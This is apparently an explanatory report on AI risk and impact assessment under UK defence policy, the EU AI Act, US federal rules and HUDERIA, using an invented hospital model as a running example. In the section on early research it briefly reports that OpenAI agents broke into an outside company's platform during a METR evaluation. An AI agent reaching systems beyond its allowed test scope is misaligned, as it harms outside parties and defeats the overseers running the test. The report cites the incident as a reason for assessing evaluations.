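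The ministry calls its implementation "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics, some had built the new rules into their existing checks, and a minority were not yet using AI. The biggest difficulty in all the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. This is a serious problem for triage, because a team with a medium-risk project is supposed to consult experts. Members of the ethics panel had asked in 2024 where the ministry would find these experts.

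According to the ministry, local practice varies but suits each organisation's risks. Outsiders cannot check this because the ministry does not report how many assessments its teams completed, how many projects received each rating, or how many projects it changed or stopped. The officers were also describing organisations whose use of AI they oversee. Their statements are good evidence that the ministry has filled the posts and lacks experts, but they do not show whether the assessments made any system safer.

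The officers expect more systems to pass from research teams to operational ones, and the organisations concerned are setting up groups to track the risks during the transfer. Suppliers may be harder to track, because a supplier whose contract ends at delivery has little reason to keep checking. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that the duty to monitor performance has not yet led to anything concrete in contracts.

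Outside reviewers also see a need for more practical help. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI. They concluded that the directive provides a foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. They analysed the directive's requirements, so their review predicts where teams will struggle but does not measure how often they do.

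By December 2025 the ministry was considering an update to the policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the panel had not met since February and that its members wanted to meet more often. At the meeting, participants discussed AI that helps people choose military targets and warned that tools used earlier in the process can have an "invisible" influence on the final decision. For example, a program that sorts intelligence reports might get a minor rating when a team assesses it alone, even if it affects whom somebody later attacks. Any organisation that scales its assessments to the stakes faces this difficulty, because the stakes of a component depend on what other people do with its output.

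### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

JSP 936 covers research but allows a lighter approach to it. The EU AI Act, by contrast, has two exemptions that exclude most work done before a system is on the market or in use. After that point, it imposes duties according to the stakes.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. A university that built a model only to study how vital signs change before patients deteriorate could rely on Article 2(6). A company developing a similar model for sale could rely on Article 2(8) until release.

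A law can reasonably be more lenient than a ministry. The ministry sets rules for its own staff and projects, whereas the Act applies to thousands of researchers who may have no lawyers, and breaking its rules on high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million. But a team exempt from the Act can still harm people, so the exemptions are a poor guide to whether it needs an ethical risk assessment.

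The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Wernick and Meding (2025) explain in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that anyone who tests a high-risk system in this way must either meet the Act's own conditions, which include writing a test plan, or use a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises the work. It makes sense for this limit to depend on people's exposure to the system rather than its maturity, because a patient in a trial can suffer the same injury as a patient in ordinary care.

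The status of precompetitive prototypes is less clear. A system that might also serve product development does not meet the "sole purpose" test in Article 2(6), and Wernick and Meding argue that researchers who work with companies often cannot foresee when their work will stop meeting it. Corporate research laboratories are a borderline case, and some commentators accept that the work of a unit such as Google Health could count as scientific research in certain circumstances.

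Article 2(8) still protects a prototype that fails the "sole purpose" test, but only while the prototype stays in development. If the researchers give it to a partner hospital that starts using it for patient care, they may have put it into service, whatever they call the arrangement.

Publication is the most disputed case. Machine learning conferences encourage researchers to post their code and models online, but Wernick and Meding note that the scientific exemption covers only putting a system into service, not placing it on the market. They argue that an upload might count as the latter even if nobody pays. Mantelero, whom they quote, thinks the Act largely does not apply to research. The Act's definition partly supports him, because it covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A university that posts a model alongside a paper can reasonably argue that its activity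 is not commercial, though a company's laboratory would find this harder to argue.

The Act can also cover a system used only internally, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A hospital that builds a high-risk model and uses it only on its own wards therefore has a provider's duties. For general-purpose models, a recital to the Act makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. People can disagree about whether that exception covers, for example, a company that uses an unreleased model to write the software it sells.

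In November 2025 the European Commission promised guidelines on both exemptions, including how they apply to the development of medical devices. Before relying on either exemption, a team should check whether final guidelines are out and whether they cover its case, rather than treat the promise as permission.

### Is early work low-risk?

Most early research is probably low-risk, and Stanford's experience with its review panel supports this. Scaling the assessment to the stage of the work is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb. It fails for early research that is high-risk, and these failures are serious because the rule gives that research the least scrutiny.

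Some research is dangerous because of what other people could do with it. A malicious reader could use a published method for finding poisonous chemicals even if nobody had built a product from it. Once people have read the method, an organisation can't take it back the way it could switch off a faulty service.

Released model weights raise a similar problem. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model or train it further, which may remove its safeguards. The team that releases them may consider the model a laboratory prototype, but someone else could put it to work the next day. The team can no longer see how people use the model, fix every copy or withdraw it. Assessors should therefore treat a release of weights as deployment to unknown users.

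How much assessment a release needs depends on what a hostile or careless stranger could do with the model. Many models can do little harm, and open weights let outside researchers look for faults that the developers missed, so not every release needs a long assessment.

Testing can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's platform during an evaluation, as the evaluator METR described in its investigation that August. A rule that treated evaluations as laboratory work would have required little assessment beforehand. When a system can act by itself, assessors need to know which computers, accounts and people it could reach during the test. They should not assume that the test environment will contain it as designed.

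Even a study with no prototype involves some risk if it uses sensitive data. A research group working at TRL 1 harms patients if it loses their records, whether or not its findings are ever used.

A team should therefore get the lighter treatment for early work only if nobody could easily use its results to cause serious harm, it is not about to release anything it cannot take back, and nothing it is testing can affect outsiders. If any condition fails, someone outside the team should review the project in proportion to its stakes. This review can still be short. If a team plans to release model weights, for example, the reviewer may need to decide only whether to release them and to whom, without working through a full list of hazards for a product that does not exist.

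### The hospital model at three stages

The invented hospital model shows how an assessment might grow. Suppose the work began at a university, where researchers used old records without names to study what changes in the hours before a patient deteriorates. With the hospital and a software firm, they then built a prototype and tested it on a year of past records. Next they ran a silent trial, using the prototype on live data without showing anyone its flags. The hospital let nurses act on the flags only after that trial, first in a supervised trial on a few wards and then in ordinary care.

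| | Basic research | Precompetitive research | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Whose records are missing or thin? Could somebody misuse the results with little further work? | Which patients does the model miss, and do the miss rates differ between groups? | Do patients do better? Do those without a flag get less attention? |
| **Evidence** | A description of the data, including the length of notes for different groups | Tests on past records, then a silent trial | Results of the supervised ward trial, including tests of the interpreter checks |
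| **Approver** | The lead researcher, after an outsider has read the assessment; an ethics committee for the use of records | A senior hospital doctor outside the project | The executive responsible for patient safety |
| **Document** | One page | A list of hazards with a rating for each right and planned mitigations, with the first page attached | A full assessment with residual risks, conditions for use and a monitoring plan |
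| **Trigger for the next review** | A plan to build a tool, or to share data or code | A plan to show flags to staff, a new partner or a release of the model | A set date, a software update, use in another hospital or a rise in missed patients |

The same fault appears in each column, but costs more to deal with in each later one. The university researchers could have noticed that notes were shorter for patients who spoke little of the local language. They couldn't have said how many patients this would harm, but they could have warned the prototype team not to rely too heavily on notes. The prototype team could measure the harm, because the test on past records showed a higher miss rate for these patients, and could still retrain the model. If nobody acted until deployment, the hospital would have to pay for interpreters every year.

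The stakes should also determine how long the silent trial lasts. In three months, about 250 of the hospital's patients would deteriorate, which is plenty for measuring the model's overall performance, but only about 12 of them would speak little of the local language. Even if the model's true miss rate for this group were 30 per cent, there would be about a one in four chance that it missed no more than two of the 12, which would be a normal result for a model with a miss rate of 10 per cent. An engineer checking whether the software was ready might therefore stop after three months, while an assessor worried about unequal treatment would ask for a longer trial or for data from several hospitals.

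In the EU, the hospital could not rely on Article 2(8) once nurses in the ward trial began to act on the flags, because it would be testing the model in real-world conditions. The silent trial is harder to classify, because the model runs outside the laboratory on real patients' data but does not change anyone's care. A careful team would ask the regulator before starting and would also check the rules on medical devices.

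The approvers in the table suit a model that could leave a dying patient without help. A model that predicted which wards would run out of clean sheets could go through the same three stages, with the same tests on past records and the same silent trial, but a one-page assessment at each stage and a ward manager's approval would be enough. The stakes could also rise early. If the university researchers discovered that their method could identify individual patients from records without names, they would need an outside panel to review the work before they published anything, even though no hospital had yet seen a prototype.

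## What must be assessed before a system is put to use?

The supervised ward trial was the first stage at which the hospital model's mistakes could harm patients. The EU AI Act places most of its requirements at about this point and divides them between providers and deployers. The provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service, must manage the product's risks. Some deployers, the organisations that use the system, must then carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers how the product could affect people where the deployer uses it.

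Both duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, neither duty is in force, because an amendment in July postponed them.

### The provider's risk management

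Under Article 9, the provider must manage risk throughout a system's life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. After release, it must use evidence from post-market monitoring to evaluate risks.

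The measures and thresholds have to suit the system's purpose. To meet this requirement, the maker of the American care-programme software would have had to test its scores against illness as well as cost.

Companies that already manage risk under other product laws can add AI-specific risks, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, to their existing process. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the European Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to do this. Much of the remaining detail will come from European standards bodies. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls this reliance on standards bodies simplistic because they do not have the right profile to deal with fundamental rights. An engineer can specify how to measure a model's error rate, but engineering expertise cannot settle how large a difference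 in error rates between two groups is acceptable.

A system with a use on the Annex III list is also exempt from these rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The provider must document that conclusion before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, welcomes the decision to keep it but points out that the entry will no longer include the reason for the exemption or the countries where the system is available. If the provider's conclusion is wrong, a deployer may skip a FRIA that should have been done, because FRIAs are required only for high-risk systems.

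### The deployer's fundamental rights assessment

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 27 as amended. Three kinds of deployer must do a FRIA before they first use a high-risk system:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- organisations, mostly banks and insurers, that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

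For public bodies and providers of public services, the duty covers every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as the control of road traffic or the water supply.

The duty to do a FRIA does not cover every high-risk system. A private company that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to do one. The invented hospital would probably not have to do one for its deterioration model either, because the model would most likely count as a medical device. That would make it high-risk under Annex I, and Article 27 covers only Annex III. A European public hospital that used software to choose patients for a care programme probably would have to do one, because Annex III includes decisions about eligibility for public healthcare services. The difference has little to do with how much harm a system could cause, since a patient whom the deterioration model misses could die within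 a day.

Article 27 requires six items. The table shows what a European hospital might write about the care-programme software if it used the same cut-offs as the American health systems.

| Required content | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | The score enrols some patients automatically and sends others to their doctors for consideration |
| How long and how often the deployer will use it | Monthly, for the two years of the contract |
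| The people and groups it is likely to affect | All registered patients, including those with low scores, who will never hear of the program |
| The specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account | Patients who have had less money spent on their care than their illness warranted may get low scores and miss extra help |
| Human oversight | Doctors review the middling scores; nobody reviews those below the 55th percentile |
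| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A named doctor can suspend automatic enrolment; patients can ask for a review |

The hospital can complete the fourth row well only if the provider has explained that the program predicts cost. If the provider described the program only as a measure of "patient risk", the hospital would have to discover the problem by itself. The fifth row is more likely to help, because an honest description of the oversight shows which patients have none.

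Article 27 requires less than the eight steps of a full assessment. A deployer has to describe risks but not rate them. It must plan what to do if harm occurs, but it does not have to compare the system with other ways of doing the job, show that the residual risk is acceptable or decide against the purchase. A recital encourages deployers to involve affected people where appropriate, but the article does not require it. A hospital could therefore complete all six items accurately, describe a serious danger to some of its patients and still start using the software.

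### Updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on its own earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This avoids much repetition, for example when a bank introduces the same credit software at a second branch. Reuse is riskier when a hospital borrows an assessment from another region, where patients may have had different access to care.

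The deployer has to update the information if it "considers" that any of the six items has changed or is out of date. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists the kinds of change that should prompt a reassessment, but here the deployer decides for itself. An agency that has never compared its error rates between groups has no reason to think that its assessment is wrong. Sweden's social insurance agency used its fraud scoring for more than a decade before journalists exposed the bias in it.

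The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template from the EU's AI Office. When an authority urgently allows a system into use for reasons such as public security, it can exempt the deployer from notification, but not from the assessment. Under Article 27, the deployer does not have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database, but banks and insurers do not have to publish anything.

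The penalty for skipping a FRIA is uncertain and will generally depend on national law, because Article 27 is not on the Act's list of breaches that can bring fines. The amendment added two other duties to that list but left this one out.

### Sharing work with a data protection assessment

Most organisations that need a FRIA will also need a DPIA, because the systems process personal data about the people they assess. Where the DPIA already meets a FRIA requirement, the amended Article 27 lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

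This is sensible for some items, since a benefits agency gains nothing by describing the same database twice. But deployers may treat the DPIA as the whole answer. Rijo reports that Mantelero's note for the Commission found that existing DPIAs pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the FRIA in the same way.

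ECNL is less worried about the cross-references, which it had recommended in its own guide to FRIAs. During the negotiations, it was more concerned that a DPIA would effectively replace the FRIA. It objected that organisations do not publish their DPIAs and that, in practice, DPIAs do not cover rights comprehensively. The adopted text better supports ECNL's view of the cross-references, because a deployer can refer to the DPIA only where it already meets a requirement. A DPIA that does not cover discrimination therefore cannot replace that part of the FRIA. EDRi's warning is about what deployers will do when nobody checks, and there is no evidence on that yet.

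The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments in one form for organisations that must do both. The user describes the project, its data and its AI system once, then checks whether each assessment is necessary. The user also considers whether the system could affect the rights of third parties and whether a less intrusive method could get the same results. The form then has a separate, detailed part for each assessment. The FRIA part uses the same four factors as Mantelero's note.

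The form is 64 pages long, with about 40 for the DPIA and five for the FRIA. The page counts exaggerate the difference, because the FRIA tables are compact and much of the DPIA part is a checklist of legal duties. But an official who has just finished 40 pages on data protection will probably be tired by page 60, so it might be better to put the FRIA first.

The two also conflict. To find out whether a system treats groups differently, a deployer often needs to know people's ethnicity, health or religion, which data protection law restricts. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers. ECNL opposes the extension, which also covers systems that are not high-risk, arguing that it conflicts with the principle of collecting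 as little data as possible and that there are other ways to address discrimination. Its worry about the breadth of the permission is reasonable. But for systems that need a FRIA, a deployer without such data may be able to do little more than guess at the fourth item on the list.

### The postponement to December 2027

Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The FRIA concerns only Annex III, so deployers have an extra sixteen months.

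The European Parliament and the Council justify the delay by the lack of standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for providers, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

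This is a good reason to postpone Article 9, because a provider needs to know which tests will satisfy the law. It is a weaker reason to postpone Article 27, because a public agency doesn't need a technical standard to write down whom a system affects and how those people can complain. The agency does need information from the provider, whose duty to supply it now starts on the same date as Article 27, so starting Article 27 earlier would have been awkward. But the agency could have asked for that information in its contract, as UNESCO recommends, and a deployer can do a FRIA now.

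The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A system on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, this applies to the type and model of a system, not to the individual copy. Suppose a company first sells a credit-scoring product in the summer of 2027 and a bank buys it in 2029, with the design unchanged. On a plain reading, the bank would not need a FRIA, even though it had never used the product. ECNL expects providers to rush systems to market for this reason. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for private banks and insurers have no such deadline.

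How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Credit models need regular retraining, and a regulator might treat a retrained model in an existing product as a new design. A change in the borrowers would not count, even though it can make an old assessment just as unreliable.

The European Commission published a draft of the FRIA template on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the template with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template's questions follow the six items in Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's duties. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission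 plans an online version.

The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft template on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, it will choose a balanced mix of uses, countries and organisation sizes. The test can show whether officials understand the questions and how long the answers take. To find out whether the template helps them identify risks, someone else would have to examine the same systems and compare the results. Volunteers are also likely to be better prepared than the average town council.

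The amendment also softened another duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. ECNL argues that this could make FRIAs worse, which is plausible because the people filling in the template will often be officials with no technical training.

### Rules for US federal agencies

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but in April 2025 the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Like Canada's assessment, these rules apply to the government's own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

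For each high-impact use, the agency has to test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers some of the same ground as a FRIA, such as the purpose and the possible effects on people, but also the expected benefit, the costs, data quality and the plan for reassessment. Somebody who did not develop the system has to review it independently, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. The last two requirements are the clearest improvement on Article 27, because they oblige a particular person to decide whether the system should go ahead.

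The memorandum gave agencies a year to apply these practices to high-impact systems and required them to stop using any that did not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. They also publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, so outsiders can see which uses an agency considers high-impact. But the inventories mostly contain agencies' own answers, and an agency that wrongly classes a system as low-impact will have no assessment of it to disclose.

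### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. HUDERIA is a non-binding method for assessing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can use it to help them apply the Council's treaty on AI.

HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors examine the system and its setting to find out which risks are likely and whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They identify the people it could affect and involve them. They then rate each possible harm by its scale, the number of people it would reach, how reversible it would be, and its probability. Finally, they write a mitigation plan that includes ways for people to obtain a remedy. They repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

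The most obvious gap in Article 27 is that it lacks HUDERIA's part on involving people. Patients who had struggled to get appointments could have told a hospital that low spending does not mean good health. HUDERIA also covers harms to institutions that are hard to describe as violations of anyone's rights. If every court in a country used the same program to summarise evidence, each defendant might get a fair hearing, but a single company would have influence over every court. HUDERIA's disadvantage is the amount of work it takes, and an agency with a small budget and no legal obligation may well choose a shorter form. If agencies do not use HUDERIA, a well-run FRIA would protect more people, even though HUDERIA is an excellent method.

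### Models without a fixed use

All these assessments start with a particular use, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, does not know who will use it or for what. The developer can still measure what the model can do. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to substantially help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon.

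The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define levels of risk in advance, largely in terms of capabilities, and decide whether the model stays within an acceptable level.

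The company then sends a model report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The company can take up to 15 more working days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, includes any outside evaluations, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. This last requirement is stricter than a FRIA, because Article 27 does not require a deployer to argue that its risks are acceptable. The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk within the organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

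These duties are already in force. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, the lawyer who wrote it, represents such providers and had found the Office very cooperative before the requests. Companies can comply without signing the code, and signing it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

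Many developers also publish a system card, a long document on a model's tests and safeguards. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards without having established that they were necessary. For severe harms, this is clearly a better way to handle uncertainty than Canada's rule of giving unknown answers the lowest score.

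The same card reports tests for bias and child safety and considers the model's own possible welfare, so these documents cover more than catastrophes. But a hospital could not learn from a low average score on a bias test whether the model summarises short nurses' notes less accurately than long ones. The code mentions fundamental rights and effects on society among the types of risk that companies should consider when looking for further systemic risks. But the companies judge which of those are systemic, and a harm that affects a few thousand patients in one region might never qualify.

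A model that stays below every capability threshold can still raise ethical questions that the tests do not cover. One is whether the people whose writing trained the model agreed to that use, although a separate chapter of the code deals with copyright. Others are who loses work because of the model and whether the people who bear its risks share in its benefits. Douglas and colleagues would also ask who had the authority to decide on those people's behalf.

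The Act relies on later assessments to catch harms that depend on a particular use. If a hospital starts using a general-purpose AI system to decide who qualifies for a public care programme, the hospital may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 9. The amended Act requires the original provider to supply documentation, technical access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider can do this with a sentence in its terms of use, and a hospital that ignored that sentence would have to assess the system without the original provider's help.

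## What should the record show after deployment?

In an assessment written before launch, an organisation can only state what it intends to do about a risk. Suppose the invented hospital launched its model because it expected nurses with telephone interpreters to find 10 of the 15 patients the model would otherwise miss. That figure is a forecast, and it could be wrong even if the hospital signs a contract with an interpreting service. The nurses might be too busy to call, or they might call every day and learn nothing that helps them spot a patient in danger.

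A rating of residual risk made on launch day assumes that the safeguards will work. Many assessment procedures never check this assumption. Canada's tool, for example, awards points for having a safeguard. After deployment, the record has to include either evidence of whether the safeguards work or a statement that nobody has any.

### What to write down

The record should describe the risk specifically enough for someone to check it later. "Bias" is too vague. An entry such as "The model misses deteriorating patients who speak little of the local language, because nurses write shorter notes about them" identifies the people, the harm and the cause, so a reader can work out which figures would confirm it.

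The record should list the mitigation beside the risk and name its owner, a person with the authority and budget to change it. If the owner is "the project team", the interpreter checks can lapse when the team moves on to other work, even though nobody decided to stop them. The record should also give the date the mitigation took effect, because harm before that date is not evidence against the mitigation, and anyone the system affected between the launch and that date had no protection.

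To show that a mitigation works, the organisation needs to count both activity and outcomes. It can tell within weeks from the number of completed interpreter checks whether staff are using the mitigation. The number of patients found late takes longer to collect, but the organisation needs it to tell whether the checks help. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at NIST workshops in 2025 raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it. A ward told to complete 90 per cent of its checks could meet that target with hurried calls, and the organisation could detect the problem only from the outcomes.

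Each measure needs a threshold, set before anyone sees the results, and an agreed response if the results don't meet it. Otherwise managers can explain away almost any figure. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and one said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring detects an anomaly.

The record of incidents should include events that hurt nobody. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, recommends logging near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections, which can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. The paper also warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. Similarly, patients who speak little of the local language are probably the least likely to complain, so the hospital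 would learn almost nothing about them from an empty complaints file.

Another field lists changes to the software, the data, the users and the setting. If staff begin in July to find more patients late, the hospital needs to know whether it installed an update in June. A revised rating of residual risk should appear next to the old one, with the reason for the change, so that readers can judge how accurate the earlier forecast was.

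The record should state who made the decision, when, and which options they rejected. Without these details, readers can't tell a decision to "continue monitoring" from doing nothing. The record should also specify what would lead to the system's withdrawal, who could withdraw it and how staff would do the job afterwards. For example, a hospital that has cut its ward rounds because of the model can't safely switch it off at short notice.

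### The hospital's record

The hospital's record for its most serious risk might look like this after seven months. All the figures and dates are invented.

| Field | At launch, 1 March | Review, 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model misses deteriorating patients who speak little of the local language: 30% in tests, against 10% of other patients | Unchanged |
| Mitigation and owner | Daily check by a nurse with a telephone interpreter; deputy head of nursing | Unchanged |
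| Date it took effect | Planned for 1 March | 1 April, because the hospital signed the interpreting contract late |
| Evidence that it works | None yet; forecast that staff will find 10% of the group's deteriorating patients late | April to September: 25 of 500 patients deteriorated. The model missed 8, the checks caught 3 of those, and staff found 5 late |
| Measures and thresholds | At least 90% of checks completed; at most 15% of deteriorating patients found late | 62% of checks completed (1,240 of 2,000); 20% found late. Both fail |
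| Incidents and complaints | Complaints line open in eight languages | Two late transfers to intensive care, both at night; one complaint, from a patient's daughter |
| Changes to the system | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 since 10 July; the supplier sent no results by language |
| Residual risk | Medium (inherent risk: high) | High |
| Decision | Launch on all wards; executive responsible for patient safety | Same executive: keep the model, add video interpreters at night from 15 October, and have a doctor see these patients every evening until then |
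| Conditions for withdrawal | Over a year, staff find more than 24% of the group late, which was the rate before the model | Added: fewer than 90% of checks completed between 15 October and the January review |

Of the two failed thresholds, the one for missing checks is the stronger evidence. If the true rate of late discovery were 10 per cent, the hospital would still see five or more late cases among 25 about one time in ten. Chance can't explain 760 missing checks. Most were due at night and at weekends, when the interpreting line was closed, and the two night-time transfers also fit this pattern. The hospital therefore knows why the mitigation is failing, although it can't yet measure how much harm the failure does.

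The rating returns to high, even though the model may be no worse than it was in March, because the medium rating assumed the checks would take place.

Keeping the model is defensible, but the decision is close. Staff found 20 per cent of the group late, compared with 24 per cent before the model, but 25 patients are far too few to show that the group is better off. Withdrawing the model would take the flags away from everyone else, and the cause of the failure looks easy to fix. The executive has given the mitigation three more months, with a doctor's round every evening until the video interpreters start, and the new condition makes it harder to keep extending that period. If the hospital had overwritten the March column, a reader in October would see that a high risk was being addressed, but not that the hospital had launched the model on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

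### Monitoring under Article 72

The hospital's record covers one deployer's use of the model. The EU AI Act gives the wider task of post-market monitoring to the provider. Under Article 72 as amended (European Commission, *Article 72*), the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers of products such as medical devices can build this work into their existing monitoring if it gives equivalent protection.

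The provider follows a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Article 72 does not list what the plan must contain. The original Act required the Commission to specify this in a binding template by February 2026, but the July amendment replaced that with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* describes the template as voluntary in its list of work for 2026.

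The new deadline falls three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to the uses in Annex III. That is too little time to design a monitoring system, negotiate with customers for their data and learn what normal performance looks like. A provider would do better to draft its own plan now and adjust it to the template later. Because the template is voluntary, a regulator may also receive plans in many forms, which would make similar products harder to compare.

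### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

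- two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Keeping a copy of every released version makes this rule easier to follow, because engineers can still study the faulty version after users move to a repaired one.

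Deadlines of this kind suit events such as a crash or a wrongful arrest better than unequal treatment, which often appears only in totals. Each of the hospital's five late discoveries looks like an ordinary miss that also happens to other patients. The possible wrong is the difference between the groups, and nobody "becomes aware" of that on a particular day unless somebody compares the rates. A threshold in the monitoring plan helps because the system's failure to meet it gives the provider a definite date.

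For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to the device rules. The same fault in the hospital's model could therefore lead to a death after a missed warning and a pattern of discrimination, which could be reported to different authorities under different laws. An authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

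Deployers must also report serious incidents. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal control of AI agents, points out that a deployer must tell the provider before the authorities, and proposes that it inform both at once. This seems right, because the provider usually knows most about the technical cause but also has the most to lose from a report, and sending a second copy takes the deployer almost no extra effort.

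The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incident reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft that September in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) and planned to issue the final version in 2026. One aim of the draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Authorities will spot fewer of these patterns if providers report only isolated events.

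The date on which Articles 72 and 73 take effect is also not entirely clear. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The two articles are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed.

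### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 gives organisations a fuller outline for the assessment document than the Act does. The document should cover:

- the scope of the assessment
- the system, including its intended and unintended uses
- the data and their quality
- the algorithms and models
- the setting in which people will use the system
- the people it affects
- its actual and reasonably foreseeable effects, including benefits, failures and misuse
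- the measures that address those harms and benefits

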